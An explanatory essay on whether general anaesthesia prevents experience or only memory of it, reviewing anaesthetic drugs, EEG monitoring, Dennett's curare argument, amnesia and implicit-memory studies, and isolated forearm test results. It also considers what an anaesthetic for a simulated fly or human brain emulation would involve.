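# Whether general anaesthesia abolishes experience or only memory, and what an anaesthetic for an emulated brain would be

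## What anaesthetists give, what they can observe, and what a brain emulation is

General anaesthesia is a reversible state that doctors induce with drugs so that a person can have surgery. The patient lies still during the operation and usually remembers nothing of it. This could be because the patient felt nothing, but it is also possible that the patient felt some or all of the operation, could not move to show it, and later forgot it. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008), in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, considered it beyond doubt that anaesthetics cause unresponsiveness and amnesia, but harder to establish how far they cause unconsciousness.

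Unconsciousness, in the strict sense, is the absence of all experience. A person has an experience whenever there is something it is like to be them, even if it is only a dream or a vague sense of floating.

The puzzle has a second, more speculative application. Neuroscientists are building software models of small nervous systems from maps of their wiring, and some hope to do the same one day for a human brain. If such a model could suffer, people experimenting on it would want an anaesthetic for it. They would then need to know which of an anaesthetic's many effects on a patient prevents suffering.

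### The drugs and what each is for

Anaesthetists pursue several aims at once. *General Anesthesia* (Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues, 2019) lists an altered consciousness in which the patient is unaware of the surroundings (called hypnosis), no later recall of events, a reduced stress response to injury, and immobility. Pain relief is closely related to reducing the stress response but not quite the same, because nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage and reaction to it, can raise the pulse of someone who feels no pain. Anaesthetists usually combine drugs because few drugs achieve all of these aims well at a safe dose.

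The main hypnotics are propofol, injected into a vein, and inhaled volatile gases such as sevoflurane and desflurane. Both strengthen the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. As the dose rises, the cortex's electrical activity slows and eventually breaks up into bursts separated by flat stretches. These drugs also prevent new memories from forming, and the gases reduce movement by acting on the spinal cord. Benzodiazepines such as midazolam work through GABA too. Anaesthetists often give one beforehand to calm the patient, and it can stop memories from forming in a person who is still awake and talking.

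Ketamine works differently, by blocking the NMDA receptor, one of the receptors through which the transmitter glutamate excites neurons. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) gives rough, overlapping ranges for intravenous doses: 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight relieves pain, 0.5 to 1 makes a person feel detached from their body and surroundings, and 1 to 2 makes them unresponsive enough for surgery. The cortex stays active throughout this range. Dexmedetomidine, a sedative that acts on the brain's noradrenaline system, produces electrical patterns close to those of deep, apparently dreamless sleep, and a lightly sedated patient will often wake when someone speaks.

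Opioids such as fentanyl relieve pain, dampen the stress response and reduce the amount of hypnotic the patient needs, but at ordinary doses they are poor hypnotics themselves. Muscle relaxants block the signal from nerve to muscle. A person given only a relaxant would lie still, unable to breathe unaided but fully awake, so stillness after a relaxant is no evidence about whether the patient is experiencing anything.

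### What the monitors measure

During surgery the anaesthetist watches for movement, tracks pulse and blood pressure, and monitors the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath. Each is an imperfect guide to whether the patient is conscious. Muscle relaxants prevent movement, and without them an arm may still pull away from the knife by reflex, which Bonhomme and colleagues count as compatible with complete unconsciousness. Pulse and blood pressure also change with nociception, blood loss and many drugs. The gas concentration shows how much drug has reached the lungs and, roughly, the brain, but the anaesthetist infers its effect from how other patients behaved at that dose. With propofol, even the dose in the brain is usually an estimate, which the infusion pump calculates from details such as the patient's weight and age.

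In many theatres, anaesthetists also use a processed electroencephalogram (EEG). An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The best-known processed version, the bispectral index (BIS), combines several features of the signal from the forehead into one number from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

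The index works tolerably well for the drugs it was designed for, which act mainly through GABA and slow the EEG in an orderly way. Ketamine instead adds fast activity. Chauhan and Khan report that when an anaesthetist adds ketamine to sevoflurane, the index can rise while hypnosis is deepening. In a randomised trial with desflurane, clinicians responded to the higher index by giving more gas. Processed indices can also mislead in small children. In a study of 50 patients aged 4 to 24 months, they were unexpectedly high in 70 per cent during otherwise stable anaesthesia.

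Those are false alarms. Missing a conscious patient is more worrying, and better engineering might not fix that error. The designers of the BIS tuned it on people whose state they had judged by their responses and later recall. An index built that way can at best predict response and recall. Bonhomme and colleagues consider such indices neither sensitive nor specific enough to separate the different conscious states that occur under anaesthesia. Seven years later, Chauhan and Khan still know of no bedside monitor that reliably distinguishes a patient with a purely inner experience from an unconscious one.

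That leaves the interview in the recovery room, which depends on memory. It misses every episode that left no memory behind.

### Consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness

In 2012 Robert Sanders, Giulio Tononi, Steven Laureys and Jamie Sleigh proposed that anaesthetists distinguish consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness instead of treating the loss of consciousness as one event. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (Luppi, Cain and colleagues, 2021) adopts the scheme for patients with brain injuries and defines the three terms. Consciousness is subjective experience, whatever the experience is about. Connectedness is consciousness of the external environment, so that external events influence what the person experiences. Responsiveness is behaviour beyond reflex in reply to a stimulus or a command.

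A dreamer is conscious but disconnected, and may go on walking along a beach in the dream while the alarm clock rings. A person in sleep paralysis is conscious and connected but unresponsive, because the muscle paralysis of dreaming sleep briefly continues after waking. They can see the bedroom and hear the traffic but cannot move. Behaviour without connected experience is harder to illustrate. A sleepwalker who opens a door and mumbles a reply may be a case, although some sleepwalkers describe something dreamlike afterwards.

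On these definitions nobody can be connected without being conscious, so the scheme's three parts are not independent. Bonhomme and colleagues reduce it to three states for use in anaesthesia. An unconscious patient has no experience of any kind, though the brain may still process sounds. A patient in disconnected consciousness has inner experience, such as a dream, but no awareness of the surroundings. A patient in connected consciousness is aware of the surroundings and can obey a command if some muscle is free to do it. In a study that kept one forearm free of muscle relaxant, about 5 per cent of patients obeyed a command just after doctors had put in the breathing tube.

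A patient who dreams or hears the surgeon's voice under anaesthesia may or may not remember it afterwards, though patients forget the voice far more often than they remember it. Even a patient who was unconscious may have an implicit memory, a trace that affects later behaviour without any recollection.

Luppi and colleagues estimate, from brain scans and EEG, that roughly 15 to 20 per cent of behaviourally unresponsive brain-injured patients may be conscious. That figure doesn't apply to anaesthesia, where a drug causes the unresponsiveness and wears off, but it does show that experienced clinicians at the bedside can miss a conscious patient when they have no movement to judge by.

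### Abolition, amnesia or disconnection

Three hypotheses about the anaesthetised patient follow from these distinctions. The abolition hypothesis is that adequate general anaesthesia stops experience, so the patient has no experience to remember. The amnesia hypothesis is that experience continues and only the memory of it is lost. In the worst version, the patient feels the incision. The disconnection hypothesis is that anaesthesia mainly cuts experience off from the outside world and the body, and that some inner experience may continue.

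For the patient, the third possibility is much closer to the first than to the second, because someone who dreams through an appendectomy does not feel it. *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep* speculates that some surgical anaesthesia is of this kind, and treats this as no problem as long as patients stay unaware of the surgery.

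One hypothesis need not hold for every drug and dose. The drugs act on different receptors, and any one of them can produce anything from light sedation to an almost flat EEG, depending on the dose. In the experiments of *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, most volunteers made unresponsive by propofol or dexmedetomidine described inner experiences when woken, but such laboratory doses are closer to sedation than to surgical anaesthesia. Chauhan and Khan cite another study in which every participant reported long, vivid dreams after ketamine and none did after propofol or xenon. Disconnection therefore seems to describe ketamine well, and abolition remains a serious possibility for deep propofol anaesthesia. A patient might even pass through several states in a single operation, with a few minutes of connected but forgotten experience around the time the breathing tube is inserted and no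 experience for the next two hours.

### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's function by simulating its parts and their connections. To build one, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. The connectome contains little about the receptors and ion channels at those synapses, so modellers also need recordings from living brains. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causes at some chosen level of detail.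 A language model trained on someone's diary would be only a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make up an answer.

The next step is to translate the map into equations. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has a voltage *V* that changes according to τ · d*V*/d*t* = (*V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V*) + *I*. Here *I* is the input from other neurons, *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the resting level to which the voltage leaks back, and τ sets how fast it leaks. When *V* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage resets, and the voltage of each downstream neuron rises or falls in proportion to the strength of the connection. More detailed models simulate individual ion channels. To run the emulation, a computer advances all these equations together in small time steps, taking in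 signals from simulated senses and sending commands to a simulated body. The numbers in the equations (thresholds, leak rates, connection strengths) are the parameters, and anyone designing an anaesthetic for an emulation would have to change them.

People want an anaesthetic for emulations because of how they plan to use them. Zanichelli and colleagues mention trying out neurological and psychiatric treatments, which presumably means giving the emulation the disorder first. They also want researchers to check emulations by disturbing them in controlled ways and comparing the results with the animal. If a model reproduces the causes of an animal's distress, it may reproduce the distress. Pausing the program should prevent that, but most experiments need it running. Restoring a saved copy afterwards is easy and erases every trace of the session, but the emulation would then be like a surgical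 patient under the amnesia hypothesis, who experiences the operation and doesn't remember it. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap from which the field took its definitions, has suggested some protections for emulations. Very little has been published on anaesthetics for them, so any design is for now an inference from what drugs do to living brains.

Only the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly have working models that approach a whole nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but a leading model of the worm in its environment includes just 136 of the neurons, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026).

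Emulation of the fly brain has come further. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of it in which every neuron had the same threshold and time constant. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that they set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the entire brain, and made it positive or negative according to the predicted transmitter. The company Eon Systems then linked this model to a simulated body. Eon acknowledges in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and that the team chose the links between brain and body by hand.

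In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues modelled a fly's brain and nerve cord together, 172,433 neurons in all, without any training (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*). Their simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. After they shuffled the wiring, keeping each neuron's number of connections, it reached 18 per cent. This is good evidence that the fly's performance depended on the real wiring.

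The same model also shows how inaccurate a simulation built from a wiring map can be. An odour activated 68 per cent of its Kenyon cells, neurons that help the fly learn smells, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a living fly. The team got near the natural figure only by cutting one class of synapse to about a seventh of its strength. Two large cells that use GABA to inhibit this region in the living fly were excitatory in the model, because the software had predicted the wrong transmitter. Imitating propofol by strengthening every GABA connection in the model would therefore miss these two cells.

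Mineault says flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His first claim is well supported, since most of the popular demonstrations he examined did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The second is harder to settle by looking at the code, because researchers don't agree on how much biological detail experience requires.

Maps of larger brains are much less complete. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that a fully proofread map of the larval zebrafish brain is still to come. The largest dense mouse reconstruction that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and Januszewski and Jain regard modelling them as out of reach for now.

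## Forgetting an experience and never having had one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for taking the amnesia hypothesis seriously in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain* (1978), which he also included in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981).

### A paralysed patient who will forget

Dennett starts with some doctors in the 1940s who mistook curare, a South American arrow poison, for a general anaesthetic and used it in major surgery. Curare relaxes the muscles but does almost nothing to the brain. The patients lay quiet, but when the drug wore off they complained that they had been conscious throughout and had felt every cut. The doctors did not believe them, perhaps because most of the patients were infants and small children. Opinion changed only after a doctor took curare himself, in an elaborate test, and confirmed the patients' reports.

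He then imagines adding an amnestic, a drug that interferes with memory. His invented amnestic does nothing during the operation but later wipes out all memory of it. Someone who received this mixture would lie still, feel everything and wake up without a complaint. Most people, he thinks, would refuse it as a substitute for anaesthesia even if it were cheaper and safer. But how does anyone know that the anaesthetics now in use are different? Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

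1. A paralysed person can be in agony without showing it.
2. A drug can remove the memory of an experience without preventing the experience.
3. A patient who received both drugs would therefore leave the same outward record as a properly anaesthetised one, namely stillness during the operation and no memory afterwards.
4. Anaesthetists routinely give muscle relaxants, and many of their other drugs impair memory.
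5. So stillness and a blank memory do not show that a patient felt nothing.

This establishes at most that amnesia could explain the record. Under the amnesia hypothesis, it actually does, which would mean that experience continues at surgical doses of hypnotics such as propofol. None of the five steps supports this claim about what hypnotics do to the brain.

The curare patients prove the point about paralysis. The claim about the matching record is a little weaker, because anaesthetists now monitor more than movement and recall, but the extra signs may not help much. *Psychology in the operating theatre* (Wang, Deeprose and colleagues, 2013) reports that most anaesthetists are taught that a paralysed patient who wakes will show it through pulse, blood pressure, tears or sweat, and that the evidence contradicts this.

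Dennett knew of no amnestic with exactly the powers he had imagined. The nearest was scopolamine, which he describes as the strongest and most reliable available, though still unreliable, and which also causes hallucinations. A prominent anaesthetist told him that staff who suspected a patient had woken during surgery sometimes gave the drug "to get us off the hook", with mixed results. This single anonymous remark from the 1970s does not show how common the practice was, but the anaesthetist evidently thought a patient could be awake during surgery and be made to forget it.

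### How drugs block memory

*Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* lists three stages of memory: encoding, storage and retrieval. In encoding, the brain puts what a person perceives into a form it can keep. Storage depends on consolidation, in which synapses stabilise and the cortex gradually takes over part of the role of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Retrieval is getting the memory back.

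Dennett's imaginary drug destroys memories that the patient already has. Most real amnestics instead prevent lasting memories from forming while the drug is active, an effect called anterograde amnesia. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia* (Kaplan and Hunsberger, 2023) describes a 1972 study in which an intravenous dose of the benzodiazepine diazepam impaired recognition memory in 90 per cent of the women who received it. The effect peaked within two or three minutes and lasted about an hour. General anaesthetics also cause mainly anterograde amnesia. The current explanation, according to *Neural oscillations and memory*, is that new memories fail to consolidate, though the precise mechanism is unclear.

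A person in this state can be awake and talking. Doctors often give midazolam for endoscopy, and Wang and colleagues report that many patients afterwards remember nothing and wrongly assume they were unconscious. The same thing can happen as an anaesthetic wears off. In the trial reported in *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam*, researchers counted patients as conscious again once they could recall their own name. Patients given propofol kept memories from after that point, but those given remimazolam, a newer benzodiazepine, did not.

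*Amnesia after Midazolam and Ketamine Sedation in Children* strongly suggests that some children were distressed during a procedure and later forgot their distress. It covers 35 children who had midazolam, some with ketamine, for a procedure lasting about 25 minutes. None was deeply sedated. Afterwards 29 had no memory of the procedure, and amnesia was more common among the children who had behaved negatively during it. The groups were too small for a statistical test, and only 18 of 34 caregivers agreed that the child had forgotten, so the true rate of amnesia may be lower.

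A drug may also impair memory of what happened before it was given, as the anaesthetist with the scopolamine hoped. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* (Moon, Esfahani-Bayerl and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this in patients having eye-muscle surgery. The patients heard a list of 15 words five times and then had about an hour of propofol anaesthesia. The anaesthetic began about 13 minutes after learning for one group of 24 and about 105 minutes after learning for another 24. Roughly two hours after it ended, the early group recalled a median of 67 per cent of the words and the late group 93 per cent. Healthy volunteers who had no anaesthetic recalled 87 per cent after a similar delay. The early group did about as well as the others when the researchers read out a longer list and asked which words were familiar.

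So propofol can weaken a memory that formed shortly before the injection, but patients still recalled most of the words. Recognition may also have seemed unaffected partly because the test was easy. A follow-up, *Propofol differentially modulates the consolidation of schema-related and -unrelated memory*, again found no effect on recognition, but nearly everyone scored close to the maximum. Scopolamine is a different drug, and a word list is not much like waking during surgery. But if the comparison holds, a dose after the event should give the patchy results the anaesthetist described.

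Some memories that seem lost may still exist but be hard to retrieve. Kaplan and Hunsberger describe rodents that learned to avoid an unpleasant chamber while under diazepam. When given another dose before the test, the animals avoided the chamber about as well as controls, perhaps because the memory was easier to retrieve in the state in which it had formed. A similar experiment with lorazepam found no such effect. If the effect occurs in people, some patients who report nothing after surgery may still have a memory of it that they cannot retrieve without the drug.

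### Separate targets for memory and sedation

The patients who talk and then forget show that a low dose can take away memory without taking away responsiveness. Experiments on mice suggest that amnesia and unconsciousness come from at least two effects, rather than being the mild and severe forms of one.

Most hypnotics act on the GABA<sub>A</sub> receptor, a ring of five protein subunits around a channel. The subunits come in several versions, and the combination varies between brain regions. Receptors with the alpha-5 subunit are especially common in the hippocampus. Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic that makes GABA<sub>A</sub> receptors respond more strongly, blocks memory even at doses too low to anaesthetise. In earlier experiments, etomidate did not impair learning in mice bred without alpha-5 subunits.

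Zhu, Abdulzahir and colleagues (2023), in *Control of contextual memory through interneuronal α5-GABAA receptors*, removed the α5 subunit from one type of cell at a time. On the first day they gave mice etomidate and let them explore an unfamiliar chamber. On the second day they put the mice back without the drug and shocked them immediately. A mouse shocked this soon learns to fear the chamber only if it already knows it, because it has no time to take the place in before the shock. On the third day the team measured how much each mouse froze in the chamber, which showed whether it had learned the chamber under etomidate. The drug had worn off before the shock, so it could not have made the shock hurt less.

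Normal mice froze much less if they had explored under etomidate. Mice without the alpha-5 subunit in their pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex and hippocampus, froze as much after etomidate as after saline, although the drug had sedated them as heavily as it did their normal littermates. Removing the subunit from inhibitory interneurons also protected memory, but those mice were less sedated than their littermates, so the pyramidal-neuron result separates amnesia from sedation more clearly.

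Other subunits matter more for sedation. Abdulzahir, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, gave etomidate to mice with a mutation that makes the beta-2 subunit insensitive to it. After the drug, normal mice were motionless about 80 per cent of the time and the mutants less than 4 per cent. The same mutation in beta-3 did not have this effect, but earlier experiments had linked beta-3 to immobility during a painful stimulus. Both subunits contribute to the loss of the righting reflex, the usual proxy for hypnosis in mice.

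The separation is only partial. Abdulzahir and colleagues could not test whether their mutants resisted amnesia, because both kinds remembered poorly even without a drug. Benzodiazepines may also work differently from etomidate. Kaplan and Hunsberger think benzodiazepine amnesia depends more on the alpha-1 subunit, which other experiments have also linked to sedation.

These results give the amnesia hypothesis some support, since a drug can impair memory through receptors that it does not need for sedation. But they also count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which an anaesthetic affects only memory. Etomidate still sedates a mouse whose memory it can no longer block, so it must have another effect on the brain. Measuring freezing or the righting reflex cannot show whether that effect stops experience at higher doses.

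### Injection pain that patients forget

Propofol often burns as it enters the vein, in the last seconds before the patient loses consciousness. For *Incidence and predictors of postoperative recall of propofol injection pain* (Bellouni, Clanet and colleagues, 2026), anaesthetists in Brussels recorded how 1,043 adults reacted to the injection. The next day, interviewers who had not seen those records asked the patients whether they remembered any pain from the injection. During the injection, 676 patients (65 per cent) had grimaced, complained, pulled the hand away or reacted in some other way. Only 102 (about 10 per cent) remembered pain, which they typically rated 7 out of 10.

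Bellouni and colleagues suggest that many of the reactions were quick reflexes, and that patients lost consciousness before they could encode the pain. A reflex could explain a hand that jerks away, but it is a poor explanation for the 130 patients who complained aloud, 116 of whom reported no memory of pain the next day. A spoken complaint from someone who was fully awake moments earlier is about the best evidence of pain available, so at least some of the patients who remembered no pain had probably felt it. Premedication can't explain most of the forgetting, because only 4 per cent of the patients had taken midazolam.

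The reactions are a rough measure of pain, though. The largest category was "other", and nobody asked the patients to rate the pain as it happened. Reactions also didn't predict memory. Of the patients who remembered pain, 68 per cent had reacted, against 65 per cent of those who did not remember it. If reactions tracked pain closely, and worse pain were easier to remember, the gap should have been wider. All of this also happened before anaesthesia had taken hold, so it shows that people can forget a sharp pain from just before they go under, but not that they feel the incision.

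The team also proposes that later recall may matter more to patients than the passing reaction, and asks whether every patient needs treatment to prevent the pain. Some patients might agree, but those given Dennett's mixture of curare and amnestic would recall nothing even if they had felt pain throughout the operation.

### Traces without recollection

If patients do feel surgery and forget it, they might keep a trace of it that they cannot consciously recall. In 1965 the psychiatrist Bernard Levinson, a former anaesthetist, looked for such a trace. According to Wang and colleagues, he anaesthetised ten dental patients and staged an emergency halfway through each operation. He called for the surgery to stop, said the patient's lips were too blue, and announced that he would give more oxygen. When he hypnotised the patients a month later, four repeated his words verbatim and another four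 remembered something of the operation.

The result is startling, but the evidence is weak. Levinson ran both the fake crisis and the hypnosis, so he knew what he hoped to hear and could have prompted it unintentionally. All ten patients went through the same script, so there was no comparison group to show how much a hypnotised person might guess or invent.

Later researchers mostly dropped hypnosis and tested for priming, an effect of earlier exposure on what comes to mind. They played words to patients during surgery, and afterwards showed them the first few letters of a word and asked them to complete it. If patients who had heard "custard" completed "cus" as "custard" more often than patients who hadn't, the word had left an implicit memory.

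Linassi, Obert and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Memory and Anesthesia*, pooled 61 studies with 3,906 patients, excluding any that relied on hypnosis. Implicit memory appeared in 43 of 119 separate groups of patients, which is 36 per cent of groups, not of patients. It was more common after general anaesthesia (42 of 103 groups) than after deep sedation (1 of 16), which seems the opposite of what one would expect.

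They explain this by noting that the sedated patients usually heard the words when no surgery was going on, whereas most of the others heard them during surgery. Nearly all the general anaesthetics also included a muscle relaxant, which allows the anaesthetist to use less of the hypnotic. A painful stimulus might then rouse a patient for a moment, or release stress hormones that strengthen memory without waking the patient. But in the same data, groups whose anaesthesia the team judged to be light had almost the same rate of implicit memory as the rest, 37 against 36 per cent. The team had to judge this from published drug doses, which may have been too crude a method to show a difference. The sedation result rests on 16 groups and is one of twenty comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

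Some of the traces may therefore come from brief waking, but others probably do not. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which patients under propofol had no muscle relaxant, so they could have moved or spoken if they had woken up. None did, yet afterwards they completed word beginnings with words they had heard during surgery more often than expected by chance. This is decent evidence of priming without waking, but not proof, because a person can be conscious without responding.

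Priming does not require experience. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can correctly guess that there is a cross on a screen while insisting that they see nothing. Augusto's *Unconscious knowledge* (2011) uses blindsight to illustrate knowledge that guides a person's behaviour without their conscious access to it. An anaesthetised brain might likewise register the sound of a word, and change slightly as a result, without the patient hearing anything.

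Failure to find a trace also doesn't show that there was no experience. Wang and colleagues list four combinations of consciousness and memory that can occur under anaesthesia. In two of them, the patient is conscious and keeps either an explicit or an implicit memory. They leave out the conscious patient who keeps neither. This case matters most for the amnesia hypothesis, and no memory test given afterwards could detect it.

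### Dennett's reply to his own puzzle

The best examples of forgotten experience come from people who were still responding, such as the talkative endoscopy patients and those who complained as the propofol went in. The amnesia hypothesis holds during surgery only if experience continues once the dose is high enough to abolish those responses. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that neither unresponsiveness nor missing recall can directly establish that experience is absent. By the same reasoning, neither can establish that it is present.

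Dennett did not think that general anaesthetics worked like his mixture. The ones he considered suppress the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that arouses the cortex. Signals from the wound still reach the cortex but fail to set off the usual spread of activity, so the brain never finishes analysing them. He thinks pain normally requires that analysis, and concludes that general anaesthetics "are not misnamed".

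The physiology is nearly fifty years old, but this is the right kind of reply because it appeals to evidence about the hypnotic instead of relying on the patient's silence. The word "normally" is its weak point, because researchers learned what pain requires from people who could say whether they were in pain, and the argument extends that finding to people who can't. Dennett also saw that it would not cover every drug, and he was uneasy about ketamine, which does not depress the reticular formation and often left patients with terrifying hallucinations.

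He also mentions the neurophysiologist Mary Brazier's suggestion that anaesthetics might disrupt memory so severely that the patient forgets each moment as it passes. The brain could then never hold a sensation long enough to recognise it as pain, and on that theory an unrecognised pain is not a pain. Someone who thinks that a pain can hurt without being recognised will reject the last step. But the timescale matters, because losing every signal within a fraction of a second might prevent suffering, whereas a patient who forgets an hour later has already suffered.

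Under light sedation the forgetting is of the slow kind. Wang and colleagues note that long-term memory fails before language and working memory, the short-term store that lets a person follow a sentence. To find out what happens at higher doses, someone has to question the patient during the operation. Dennett pointed out that a paralysed patient could still answer in principle, because electrodes could pick up signals in the motor nerves. Anaesthetists can more simply keep the muscle relaxant out of one forearm and ask the patient to squeeze.

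## Obeying commands under anaesthesia: the isolated forearm technique

Michael Tunstall, an obstetric anaesthetist, described this test in 1977 as a way to check whether women were awake during caesarean sections under general anaesthesia. The patient responds during the operation, so the result does not depend on what she remembers afterwards. Researchers now treat it as the standard test for connected consciousness in a paralysed patient, and judge EEG monitors against it.

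### How the test works

Muscle relaxants travel in the blood, so a tight cuff can keep them out of one arm. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, the protocol for a study of young adults, sets out the steps:

1. The anaesthetist gives the hypnotic, then inflates a cuff around one forearm to 50 millimetres of mercury above the patient's systolic blood pressure, which stops blood from entering the hand.
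2. The anaesthetist injects the muscle relaxant, which paralyses the rest of the body.
3. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand".
4. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher begins a longer set of commands, lasting up to two minutes. Someone who responds may also hear a harder one, such as to squeeze twice if in pain.
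5. The researcher stimulates a nerve electrically to check that the hand was able to move. After 20 minutes, the cuff comes off.

An arm without blood soon becomes numb and weak, which limits how long the cuff can stay on. The hand often remains usable after the cuff is deflated. Pandit (2025) explains in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* that by then the relaxant has bound to muscle elsewhere or left the circulation. The anaesthetist has to inflate the cuff again before giving another dose. The Auckland team planned to repeat the commands at the first incision and every 30 minutes, whenever they could reach the hand.

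A hand can also twitch or clench by reflex. In *Isolated forearm technique*, a meta-analysis of the older studies, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) counted a patient as responding only if a verified movement followed a spoken instruction or the patient moved purposefully in an apparent attempt to communicate. They excluded random jerks and reflexes.

In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023), Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues also spoke nonsense to their patients as a control. Thirteen patients squeezed after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the opposite. If the words made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about one time in twenty, so at least some patients probably understood what they heard. But the comparison leaves out patients who squeezed after both. They might have been trying to answer, or might have gripped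 whenever someone spoke.

### How often patients respond

*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports how often patients respond to commands under anaesthesia in routine practice. Robert Sanders and colleagues tested 260 adults at six sites shortly after the breathing tube went in. Twelve (4.6 per cent) squeezed on command, and five of those twelve signalled with a second squeeze that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. The responders were younger, averaging 39 years old against 51 for the rest. Half of the responders showed signs of a stress response, compared with 2.4 per cent of the other patients, so an anaesthetist relying on those signs would have missed the other half.

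Lennertz and colleagues then tested 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11 per cent) responded, the same rate as among patients under 40 in the 2017 cohort. Women responded more often than men (31 of 232, or 13 per cent, against 6 of 106, or 6 per cent). The adjusted odds for women were 2.7 times those for men, but because so few men responded, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.6. Nobody yet knows the reason for the difference.

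Nearly half of these young responders also indicated pain, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). None of the patients remembered the commands, although one of the 338 clearly remembered the surgery. The general lack of recall is unsurprising because these drugs readily block memory.

Some patients who were paralysed except for one hand signalled that they were in pain and later had no memory of it. This is the closest evidence in this literature to the worst version of the amnesia hypothesis. But the researchers asked about pain before surgery began, so it presumably came from the tube or the tight cuff and not from a scalpel. The count is also rough, because a patient who gave no second squeeze may have been comfortable or may have stopped following the question before it ended.

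The older studies found much higher rates. Linassi and colleagues pooled 22 studies, including the 2017 cohort, and found that 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 per cent) had responded at some point. About 20 per cent responded during induction, which the team took to be roughly the first ten minutes. In the studies that also tested patients later, 31 per cent responded between then and the end of surgery, some of them while surgeons were operating.

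### Why the rates differ

A third is much too high an estimate for surgical patients in general. The 2017 cohort made up nearly a quarter of the pooled patients, and without it the rate rises to 44 per cent (381 of 871). Most of the other studies were small, and their anaesthetics varied widely. The table gives some of the results Linassi and colleagues collected.

| Anaesthetic and year of study | Patients | Responded |
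|---|---:|---:|
| Inhaled gas for caesarean section, one of two regimens (1989) | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| Propofol, with a BIS target of 55–60 (2013) | 22 | 16 (73%) |
| Midazolam and the opioid alfentanil (1993) | 32 | 23 (72%) |
| Propofol and alfentanil, with a BIS target of 60–70 (2003) | 56 | 37 (66%) |
| Isoflurane gas, with a BIS target of 55–60 (2013) | 34 | 11 (32%) |
| Routine practice at six sites (2017) | 260 | 12 (5%) |
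| Injected and inhaled drugs for induction, then gas (1997) | 68 | 0 (0%) |

Some of these patients were only lightly anaesthetised. Kerssens, Klein and Bonke (2003), in *Bispectral index compared with the isolated forearm technique*, aimed for what they called "deep sedation", with a BIS target above the usual surgical range of 40 to 60. Eight of the 22 studies were of caesareans, for which anaesthetists have traditionally kept doses low because the drugs reach the baby. Ian Russell's midazolam study is closest to Dennett's imagined mixture of curare and an amnestic. Russell concluded that the drug combination he studied produced "general amnesia" rather than general anaesthesia.

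Using an EEG monitor to set the dose didn't prevent responses. During the later part of anaesthesia, 53 per cent of patients with monitor-guided dosing responded, against 26 per cent of the rest. This doesn't show that monitoring itself causes responses, because the experimenters had mostly aimed for monitor readings at the top of the recommended range or above it. In the two 2013 studies, this led to drug concentrations at the low end of normal practice. Linassi and colleagues also found more responses at this stage with intravenous anaesthesia (45 per cent) than with gas (26 per cent), but three of the six intravenous regimens were monitor-guided, so the two effects are hard to separate.

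It is less clear how much of the variation is due to dose. Two members of the team rated the 34 regimens without knowing how many patients had responded under each, and judged 16 to be light. Patients under light regimens tended to respond more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. Being younger and having had no sedative beforehand were clearer predictors of a response during surgery. Only seven of the studies were randomised, and many had a high risk of bias.

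A gap in dosing around intubation probably matters a great deal. Some anaesthetists give a single injection of hypnotic, wait for the relaxant to work and then insert the tube. By then the hypnotic may already be wearing off, just as the patient receives one of the strongest stimuli of the procedure. In the 2017 cohort, among patients who did not have a fully intravenous anaesthetic, those who breathed an anaesthetic gas before intubation had about 80 per cent lower odds of responding. Lennertz and colleagues found that patients given continuous anaesthesia before intubation had 57 per cent lower odds. The anaesthetists chose these regimens, so other differences between patients may have contributed, but the dosing explanation fits the pharmacology and suggests an easy remedy, which is to keep giving anaesthetic until the tube is in.

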